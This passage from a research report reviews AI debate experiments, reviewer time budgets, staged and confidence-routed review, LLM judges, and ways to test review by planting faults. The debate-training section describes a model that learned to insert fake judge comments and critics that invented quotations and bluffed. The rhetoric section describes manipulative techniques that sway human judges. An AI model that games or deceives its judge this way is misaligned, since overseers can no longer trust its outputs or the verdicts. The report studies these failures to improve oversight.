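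After three levels of splitting, the chance of catching a false claim may be only 1 in 64 (¼ × ¼ × ¼), so the debaters have to repeat the process about 200 times to reach a 95% chance. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judges only to answer questions. Under their rules, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues couldn't guarantee for prover-estimator debate.

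An imperfect judge would need many more repetitions. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of the final subclaims, with independent errors. An honest Alice would then lose about 10 of the 200 repetitions, so rejecting her claim after a single loss would mean rejecting almost every true claim. The judge would have to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would, and would need about 3,000 repetitions to do this with 95% reliability.

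Other theorists have begun to allow for such mistakes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider a judge who is occasionally wrong while an AI learns from debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. An organisation would have to measure both rates for its own reviewers.

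### Five experiments with human judges

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages. The judges, who had not read the whole passage, did no better with these arguments than without them, even after a second round of replies. Excerpts people picked from the passage did help.

Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023. Michael describes the set-up in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters, who were people with debating experience, had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not. They could use certified quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. The judge could also question them over several rounds.

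In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story but used AI models as debaters. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the best one.

The judges in those experiments had little reason to favour either answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims about the disease before and after three rounds of discussion with one or two copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and answered their questions. The judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim.

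Carro and colleagues, who found that panels of judges gained from voting, also tested people judging alone. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the technology under debate. None of the judges had a source text, and only those in the consultancy group could ask questions.

| | What the judge had | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
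|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | One or two rounds of arguments | No gain | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotations, several rounds, questions | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations, several rounds | 88% | Lower than with debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources, three rounds, questions | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Three short rounds | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

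The arrows compare the same group's accuracy before and after. The percentages in different rows aren't comparable, since the questions varied in difficulty.

The first two experiments differed in several ways, including the number of rounds, the judge's questions and the debaters' skill, so it is unclear which difference made debate work. Access to the right passage probably mattered a lot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the mistakes in Michael's consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could quote.

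This makes debate promising for a reviewer who has no time to read a long file, but is weaker evidence that debate helps a reviewer who has read the whole file and still can't follow it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than better checking.

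### Judges who already have an opinion

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's main advantage over consultancy was that it misled judges less often. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Both protocols helped the sceptics, and the difference in how much they helped could have been due to chance. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate, though still too high.

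The experiment had no group that got the same sources and 11 minutes but no AI arguments, so it can't show how much of the seven-point gain came from hearing both sides and how much came from having more evidence and more time to think.

Carro and colleagues found a gain that looks larger, but their debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and their consultancy group started slightly above it. Judging by the percentages, 38 of the 92 people in the debate group were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The debate group's final accuracy was nine points higher than the consultancy group's, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups this small. The rise within the debate group is stronger evidence than the difference between the groups.

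Judges who were confident after reading a debate were more often right. Of all the judges who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61% chose the right statement. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. An organisation could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

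Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about an aspect of the technology that hadn't been debated. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question and 58.4% on the new one. The 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, though it might mean that the debate had corrected a general belief.

### Debate against an adviser who is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is a harsh comparison, because real AI systems are right more often than that. The data from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to work out what happens with a better adviser. This table shows how many judges were right after a consultancy:

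| | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Taking each row as a whole, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when the consultant was wrong. If these rates held with a consultant who was right 90% of the time, judges would be right 79% of the time overall, compared with 70% after a debate. They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted everything the consultant said. Debate gives higher average accuracy only if the consultant is right less than about 70% of the time.

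Debate looks better if the aim is to catch mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and judges who hear a debate are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. They would catch about 70 of the mistakes and wrongly reject 270 correct answers, while judges who hear only the AI's own case would catch about 37 and wrongly reject 145. Judges who knew the AI was usually right would probably trust it more, so those who hear only its case would catch fewer than 37. Debate therefore makes more sense as a check on answers where a missed mistake would be serious than as a way of answering ordinary questions.

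Recchia and colleagues tested people who did know this. Reading arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The comparison may still have been skewed, because nobody had trained the adviser to be persuasive. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

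### When the judge can see everything

Researchers have mostly used AI judges to study debates in which the judge sees all the material, because they need far more verdicts than they could afford to buy from people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on a range of tasks. When the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues report that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

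Elasky and colleagues used a fairer form of consultancy, in which the AI defends its own answer instead of one assigned by the experimenters. In their version of debate, a critic sees that answer and decides whether to agree with it. They tried five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. The improvement was 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those three pairs, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers with debate and rejected about as many right ones as they did without it.

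In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge largely stopped checking and summarised the disagreement instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also contained the most capable models. A later account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

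Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit and used fewer resources. If this is also true of people, a reviewer with little time would benefit more from reading one good objection than a long exchange. But Parrish's judges did not benefit from short exchanges, and Michael's used the later rounds to ask questions, which these AI judges couldn't do.

Results with AI judges don't reliably predict results with human judges. Debate helped the people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Among AI judges that weren't prompted to hold particular beliefs, it significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain than people who had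 never heard of the technology.

### Rhetoric that works on people

Debate gives both sides a reason to persuade, whether or not they are right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a debater can gain from style. Each of their 369 judges read a debate between two AI systems about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: repeating an early framing, using logical fallacies, adding jargon or writing at greater length. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

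On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment can't show which one to guard against. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect, though training could produce stronger rhetoric.

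Banning false statements wouldn't remove the problem, because the debaters in that experiment already had instructions not to invent facts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that framing can change how people interpret true evidence.

Random mistakes by judges slow training but don't favour either side. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because debaters can learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of disputed points but always gets one kind of statistical question wrong. A debater that can steer half of its debates towards such questions will win those debates without a true argument, and the judge's average accuracy would not reveal this weakness. Carro and colleagues cite work by Konstantinos Voudouris and others on this risk, known as judge hacking. They acknowledge that their own experiment, which used assigned statements and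 no training, measured how judges do on average rather than against the worst claims a debater could find.

### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain in a judge's accuracy from training models to debate. Earlier attempts had shown no significant improvement.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate could stop a model from exploiting its judge during training. They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge, a weaker Gemini model, accepted its answer. In the debate version, copies of the trained model also acted as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the answer. The researchers did not use the true answers for training, but could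 use them to see when the judge was wrong.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model learned to insert comments that looked as if they came from the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Even models told to mislead the judge ended up solving the problems correctly, presumably because that was the easier way to win.

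But the critic also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though the limit also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. A rebuttal from the other side partly made up for the judge's weakness.

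Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which another team got a less encouraging result. Training made the answers more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the exploitation got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect the problems were too easy. The starting model could already solve most of them, so the other team had restricted how long it could reason.

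Both experiments used AI judges with fixed weaknesses. People might notice a comment that impersonates them, but they have their own weaknesses and get tired. Kenton and colleagues also had an answer key that exposed the critic's tricks, so they could adjust the word limit. On a fuzzy task with no answer key, a developer would see the critic winning more often but could not directly tell whether it had become better at finding faults or at persuading the judge.

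## How should a protocol set time, team size and task size together?

Debates, panels and split tasks all use reviewers' time, and no organisation has an unlimited supply of it. Naito writes the limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* is the number of reviewer-minutes each one needs, and *C* is the number of reviewer-minutes available.

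In Naito, *L* includes the time it takes to read a passage, to work out what kind of statement it makes, such as a fact or an opinion, and to act on the verdict, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate AI doesn't reduce the last two.

### Too many outputs for the reviewers

Suppose five reviewers each have 300 usable minutes a day, or 1,500 in total. An AI produces 100 outputs a day, and a proper review takes 60 minutes. Reviewing every output would take 6,000 minutes a day, so the reviewers have a quarter of the time they need. They can review a sample, review only the outputs that look risky, shorten the reviews, or have the AI produce fewer outputs.

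To compare these choices, suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 10 of the 100 outputs contain a fault. A reviewer first spends 10 minutes on orientation, finding out what the output is for and how it fits together. They can recognise 80% of faults, and they find a recognisable fault within *t* further minutes with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/20). They correct every fault they find.

| What the organisation does | Outputs released | Faults released |
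|---|---|---|
| Reviews a random 25 for 60 minutes each, releases the rest unread | 100 | 8.2 |
| Reviews all 100 for 15 minutes each | 100 | 8.2 |
| Reviews a random 50 for 30 minutes each, releases the rest unread | 100 | 7.5 |
| Reviews the riskiest 50 for 30 minutes each, if they contain 8 of the faults | 100 | 6.0 |
| Produces only 25 and reviews each for 60 minutes | 25 | 0.7 |

Fifteen-minute reviews do badly because reviewers spend two-thirds of the time getting oriented, and sixty-minute reviews do equally badly because reviewers find little in the last half hour. The best length here is about 27 minutes, but reviewers still catch only a quarter of the faults. Only producing less makes each released output much safer, with faults in 2.7% of them instead of 6–8%, but it means the organisation produces 75 fewer outputs a day.

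Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that doubling their number postpones it by 2.6 years if the review load grows by 30% a year. Slowing the growth helps more, and a cap on submissions can do that without anyone judging their content. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. A cap also keeps out good work. Naito also admits that the inequality is an untested hypothesis about institutions. But a company reviewing its own AI's outputs controls *V* directly, so it can set the cap at a level its reviewers can handle.

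### One reviewer or several

Suppose the organisation allots 60 reviewer-minutes to each output. It can give them all to one person or divide them equally among several, who work separately and report any fault they find. After 10 minutes of orientation, each of *n* reviewers has *t* = 60/*n* − 10 minutes to search.

If the reviewers have independent blind spots, meaning that each one fails to recognise a different, random 20% of faults, the share of faults they all miss is

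[1 − 0.8(1 − e^(−*t*/20))]^*n*.

If they all fail to recognise the same 20%, it is

0.2 + 0.8e^(−*nt*/20).

| Reviewers | Search time each | Total search time | Missed, independent blind spots | Missed, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 24% | 31% |
| 4 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 46% | 49% |

Every extra reviewer spends 10 minutes on orientation, which leaves less time for searching. A second reviewer with different blind spots can recognise most of the faults that the first can't, which raises the share that at least one of them could recognise from 80% to 96%. This gain slightly outweighs the lost search time. If both have the same blind spots, the second can't recognise any faults that the first can't, so one person does best. Four reviewers do badly in both cases because they have hardly any time left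 to search.

The best team size also depends on the total reviewing time. If reviewers' blind spots are independent, adding a second reviewer helps only when the output gets more than about 55 minutes in total. With 120 minutes in total, three reviewers do best and miss 5% of faults, while one reviewer would miss 20%. If reviewers share the same blind spots, one reviewer is always best.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If half of each person's blind spot is shared, one reviewer working for an hour misses about 27% of the faults, and so do two reviewers who split the hour. An organisation that doesn't know how much its reviewers' errors overlap therefore has little reason to split one hour between two people, but good reason to split two hours.

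AI reviewers show the effect of shared blind spots. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had expert scientists assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Three human reviewers raised 11.5 distinct issues per paper, while three AI reviewers raised 3.1. Three people made 3.9 distinct points per paper that were correct, significant and well supported. Two people and an AI also made 3.9, one person and two AIs made 3.5, and three AIs made 1.8. Replacing one person with an AI apparently did not reduce the number of useful points, but replacing all three more than halved it.

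Larger teams also raise more false alarms, which the calculation above omits. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), going from four AI reviewers to ten increased comments per paper from 38 to 94 and false alarms from 9 to 29. If an author needs two minutes to consider each comment, the six extra reviewers add almost two hours of human work per paper.

### Splitting the output

Splitting a task into parts can shorten the time each person needs to get oriented, because someone who checks only one part has less to understand. But everyone may then miss a fault that depends on two parts together.

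Suppose four reviewers each take a quarter of the output, orientation falls from 10 minutes to 3, and searching a quarter takes a quarter as long as searching the whole. The table shows the share of faults they miss in the same 60 reviewer-minutes, assuming the reviewers share blind spots.

| Arrangement | Missed if no fault spans two parts | Missed if 10% of faults do |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 27% | 27% |
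| Four reviewers each read everything | 49% | 49% |
| Four reviewers each read a quarter | 27% | 35% |
| Four specialists each read a quarter and recognise 90% of faults in it | 18% | 26% |

Splitting the task makes a team of four workable, and the team finishes in 15 minutes instead of an hour. The team doesn't catch more faults than one careful reader unless each part goes to someone who knows more about it. Even then, the gain disappears if more than about 10% of faults span two parts. An organisation could reserve some of the time for a person who checks only how the parts fit together, though that person would need the full orientation.

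### Routing by the AI's confidence

When an organisation routes only the AI's less confident answers to people, the reliability of the combined system, according to Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, is

*v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *h*,

where *v* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the AI's accuracy on those, and *h* is the accuracy of human review on the others. The organisation tries different confidence cut-offs and chooses the cheapest one that meets its target.

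Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems answering 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers to reach 76%, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes.

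The formula also gives the minimum accuracy reviewers need. If 70% of the AI's answers go through unreviewed and 80% of those are right, reviewers must be right on at least 67% of the rest to reach 76% overall. Their average accuracy on all cases is a poor guide to whether they will reach 67%, because the cases routed to them tend to be harder. Routing still helped in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but not in the safety tasks Shi and colleagues studied.

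As a rule of thumb, *ACT as Human* (2025) suggests sending people a share of the AI-labelled items equal to the AI's error rate plus a buffer of about 10%. The buffer is needed because the AI that flags suspicious labels misses some bad ones. In four of six datasets, it nearly eliminated the loss in the final model's performance.

Risk alone may not be the best way to rank outputs for review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking them by

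risk × ease of repair × impact / review cost.

The test used 720 answers, half of them containing planted errors, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and by the formula each selected about 40% of the wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors selected by the formula, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

The test used fixed rules in place of human reviewers. The formula left more of the severe errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because these errors were hard to repair. Ease of repair should therefore count only when the purpose of the review is to repair outputs. The formula is unsuitable for a safety review, because a reviewer there can block an output without knowing how to fix it.

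People can also review selected aspects of every output, chosen with the formula from Tan and colleagues described earlier. In their study, one reviewer's judgements on all ten aspects of a paper predicted its average score with an error of about 0.7 points. Combining the AI's scores with that reviewer's judgements on just two aspects gave a smaller error in every comparison. The formula never selected ethics, but always asking people about it added only one question per paper and changed the average error by less than 0.01 points.

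### Staged review

In staged review, every output gets a first check, and only some go on to a slower or more expensive one. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which people and AI agents work together, uses two independent reviewers to check its AI judge's verdicts and a third to settle disagreements. Many breast-screening programmes read mammograms the same way.

Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of faults and raises false alarms on 5% of sound outputs, with independent errors. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 faults, the first two reviewers will disagree on about 103. If an equally good third reviewer decides only those cases, the team catches 65% of faults, the same as a majority vote of three, with about 2,100 reviews instead of 3,000. If the organisation uses some of the saved time to make the third review more thorough, so that it catches 90% of the faults it covers, the team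 catches 79% of all faults.

The third reviewer never sees the 16% of faults that both of the others miss. That share will be larger if the first two tend to miss the same faults, so it's best to choose people with different backgrounds for the first stage. An organisation can also send some outputs, such as those that could do the most harm, to the third reviewer whatever the first two think.

AI judges can fill the early stages. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a cheap judge passed the cases it was unsure about to a more expensive one. On seven sets of grading tasks, this two-stage approach matched the best single language-model judge at 6% to 47% of its cost. But according to the paper's title, the cheap judges are "wrong in the same places" as the expensive ones, so some errors would probably go uncaught in both stages.

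*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) proposes a two-step method for guaranteeing a minimum level of agreement with people when an LLM judge chooses among more than two answers. Existing methods can guarantee this only for two answers. The new method met its agreement target in 91–95% of trials with up to three stages of judges. The guarantee covers only agreement with human raters, so it doesn't protect against errors that the raters make too.

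### Extra minutes where an error costs most

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed in the 1940s, to work out how long a reviewer should spend on an output. The detection curve is the same as in the calculations above, but without orientation or blind spots. The best checking time is

κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*).

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is present, *c* is the later work that a missed fault causes, and *R* is the time it takes to repair a fault during review, all in minutes. The probability that the output is faulty is *q*. If *q* is below *q*†, checking takes more time than it saves.

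If κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of outputs are faulty. With these values, an output with a 10% chance of a fault should get about 12 minutes of checking, or 24 if a missed fault would do ten times as much harm. When reviewers are too busy to give every output its ideal time, the differences in checking time should stay the same among the outputs they do check, so one with ten times the expected harm of another should still get about 11.5 minutes more.

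The formula also implies that a more accurate AI won't reduce the number of faults that get through, as long as checking is still worthwhile, because reviewers check for less time and faults still get through at the rate *q*†. This assumes reviewers would find every fault given enough time. If they can't recognise 20% of faults, those get through however long the review takes, and a more accurate AI would produce fewer of them.

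Reviewers who overestimate the AI will check too little. If they think errors are ten times rarer than they are, they save about 12 minutes of checking per output but cause a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra faults. If they think errors are ten times more common than they are, they lose only about 7 minutes. An organisation that is unsure of the AI's error rate should therefore assume a high one.

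Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer of business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It also tended to check either everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually as the formula recommends. Nobody has tested the formula on people, and the exact times it gives depend on the assumed detection curve.

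### Combining human audits with an automated judge

Sometimes an organisation only needs to know what share of outputs is right. People can label a random sample, or an AI judge can mark thousands of outputs while people measure how often the judge is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows which method is cheaper.

Let θ be the share of outputs that are right, *s* the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, α the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and *q* the share of all outputs it accepts. The corrected estimate is θ = (*q* − α) / (*s* − α). If a judge's verdict costs *c*ₗ and a human label costs *c*ₕ, using the judge is cheaper for the same precision when

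(√*A* + √(*D* × *c*ₗ/*c*ₕ))² < θ(1 − θ),

where

- *A* = [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(α(1 − α))]² / (*s* − α)²
- *D* = *q*(1 − *q*) / (*s* − α)²

*A* reflects the uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and *D* reflects the uncertainty from judging a limited number of outputs. Both grow quickly if the judge accepts wrong outputs almost as often as right ones.

Few judges pass this test. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models judge one another's answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. Even if the judges' verdicts had been free, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model would have saved human labels on text questions, and none would have saved any on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. In practice the results would be somewhat worse, because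 the formula leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge's errors.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) instead uses AI ratings only to make the estimate from human ratings more precise. The AI rates every output, and people rate a random subset. If *n* human ratings would be enough without the AI, the number needed with it can fall towards *n*(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between AI and human ratings. For example, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings alone if ρ² is 0.7.

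The two methods can give opposite answers about the same judge. Suppose 80% of outputs are right, the judge accepts 95% of those, and the organisation wants a standard error of two percentage points. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing and are unlimited, the formulas give these numbers of human labels:

| Judge | Correcting the judge's total | Adjusting a random human sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
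| Accepts 20% of wrong outputs | 288 | 175 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong outputs | 613 | 256 |

Kim's method looks better whenever people can rate a random subset of the outputs. It also lets people rate more outputs on topics where the AI predicts human ratings poorly, though in Kim's examples this reduced the number of human ratings needed by at most 13%. Both methods treat the human label as correct, so if reviewers miss a quarter of the faults, the estimate will be too optimistic however many outputs the AI rates.

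### More items or more ratings per item

Someone collecting ratings to train a model can have 3,000 items rated once or 1,000 items rated three times. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the first option gives 3,000 labels that are 75% accurate, and the second gives 1,000 majority labels that are 84% accurate.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, concluded that rating each item once is best if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. A model trained on many items can average out random mistakes and benefits from the greater variety. The result assumes two possible answers, a plentiful supply of new items and raters who each label many of them. It also depends on an algorithm that identifies unreliable raters by how often they disagree with the trained model. In experiments with image labels, rating once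 was best even when raters were much less accurate, but with an older algorithm, up to five ratings per image worked better.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes one rating per comparison as typical for RLHF. But collecting more items, or more ratings per item, will not correct a mistake that most raters share, so the model will learn that mistake.

A compromise is to keep asking for ratings until the answer is clear enough. In simulations for *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), this allowed roughly 23% to 50% more images to be labelled for the same money.

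The choice between more items and more ratings per item is different when the ratings are used to compare two models. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can make the result more reproducible, because a few ratings don't show how much people disagree. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of ratings per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits.

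An organisation can also spend the money on more careful ratings. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared accurate labels costing a notional $1 each with weaker labels from a small AI model costing $0.10 each. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best with $256 to $512, and buying only accurate labels worked best from about $1,000. Larger models seemed to need fewer labels, which would make accurate labels the better choice at smaller budgets.

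Carelessly chosen data may add almost nothing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, found that adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons to the starting set brought hardly any benefit, whereas 290,000 carefully selected ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) found that one widely used set of human preferences trained much worse models than another, even after duplicates were removed and the topics restricted.

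### Which setting to change

Giving reviewers more time, adding reviewers or splitting the task into more pieces helps only if it addresses the cause of their mistakes. This table matches the main causes to the settings that should change.

| Main cause of error | Setting to change | What would help little |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | More minutes per output, with fewer outputs if necessary | Dividing the same minutes among more people |
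| Scatter between reviewers | More independent ratings, or a shared rubric | A longer review by one person |
| Shared blind spot | A reviewer with different training, or a test that doesn't rely on the reviewers' judgement | More reviewers with the same background |
| Missing knowledge | A specialist, or evidence the reviewer can check | More minutes for the same reviewer |
| Excessive size | Smaller parts, plus someone to check how they fit together, or a shorter output | More people who each read everything |

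## How can an organisation test whether its review works?

An organisation has to know how many faults its reviewers miss, and of what kind, before it can choose which setting to change. It can't learn this from its ordinary records. The reviewer in the first worked example approved 939 of 1,000 outputs and caught 12 of the 20 faults. Someone who rejected 61 outputs at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one fault. A signature is even weaker evidence. Agreement between reviewers isn't reliable evidence either, because two reviewers who approve everything unread agree 100% of the time.

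Approval rates can expose very poor review. If 5% of outputs are faulty and reviewers reject only 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the faults. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. This holds only if the operator has seen enough outputs. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has an 82% chance of finding nothing to override in 200 outputs.

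### Planting faults

A more direct test is to plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

1. Someone outside the review team writes realistic faults of each important kind and records where they are.
2. That person slips them into the normal workload, along with similar sound outputs to measure false alarms.
3. The reviewers work as usual. A fault counts as caught only if a reviewer identifies it, not if they reject the output for another reason.
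4. Someone removes every planted fault before anyone uses the output.
5. The organisation calculates a detection rate for each kind of fault.

If reviewers catch all *n* planted faults, the organisation can be 95% confident that their miss rate on such faults is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a team catches all 60 planted faults, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 4.9%, because a team that missed 5% of such faults would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 60. This limit applies to the team as a whole, and if ten reviewers each saw six of the faults, the limit for any one of them is 39%. If the team misses 6 of the 60, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. To reliably notice a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60%, an organisation needs about 80 planted faults before the change and 80 after it.

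If one output in 100 contains a planted fault, a team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week takes six weeks to review 60 planted faults. Planting faults at a higher rate would be quicker, but people miss fewer faults when faults are common, so the result might not hold once the planting stopped. Reviewers who suspect a test may also take more care, which could be one reason the radiologists in the mammogram study did better in the laboratory than in the clinic.

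### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Lijo planted several kinds of wrong figure in business briefs and limited how many figures an AI reviewer could look up. The reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, which made the same figure appear twice in the brief, but only 44–67% of the other kinds. An organisation could therefore raise its measured detection rate by planting more copied figures. Lijo also planned to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the model that wrote the briefs made no errors in 140 of them.

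Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own faults by the miss rate on faults planted independently of the AI. If reviewers miss 30% of the AI's own faults but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and a test that used only planted faults would greatly underestimate how often reviewers miss the AI's own. To calculate the ratio, someone has to find some of the AI's own faults in another way, such as a much slower expert check. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes. The planted faults should also stay secret and change regularly, in case an adversary learns to get past them.

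Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in software. They also found 18 real, previously unknown ones. If real vulnerabilities were as likely to be found as planted ones, the software contained about 21 of them, so about three remained. If they were half as likely to be found, it contained about 42, so about 24 remained.

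### Known answers and blind second reviews

An organisation can avoid artificial faults by reusing real outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows, perhaps because specialists spent a day on each one. It mixes these outputs into the reviewers' workload without the specialists' verdicts, then compares the two sets of verdicts. But specialists miss faults too. Suppose the outputs contain 100 faults, the specialists found 80, and the reviewers catch 60 of those 80 but none of the other 20. The measured detection rate is 75%, but the true rate is 60%.

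A blind second review needs no answer key. A second reviewer checks a random sample of outputs, including approved ones, without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. Someone then confirms which of the reported faults are real, since false alarms would distort the result. If the first reviewer found *A* faults, the second found *B*, and *C* faults were on both lists, the estimated total is

*A* × *B* / *C*.

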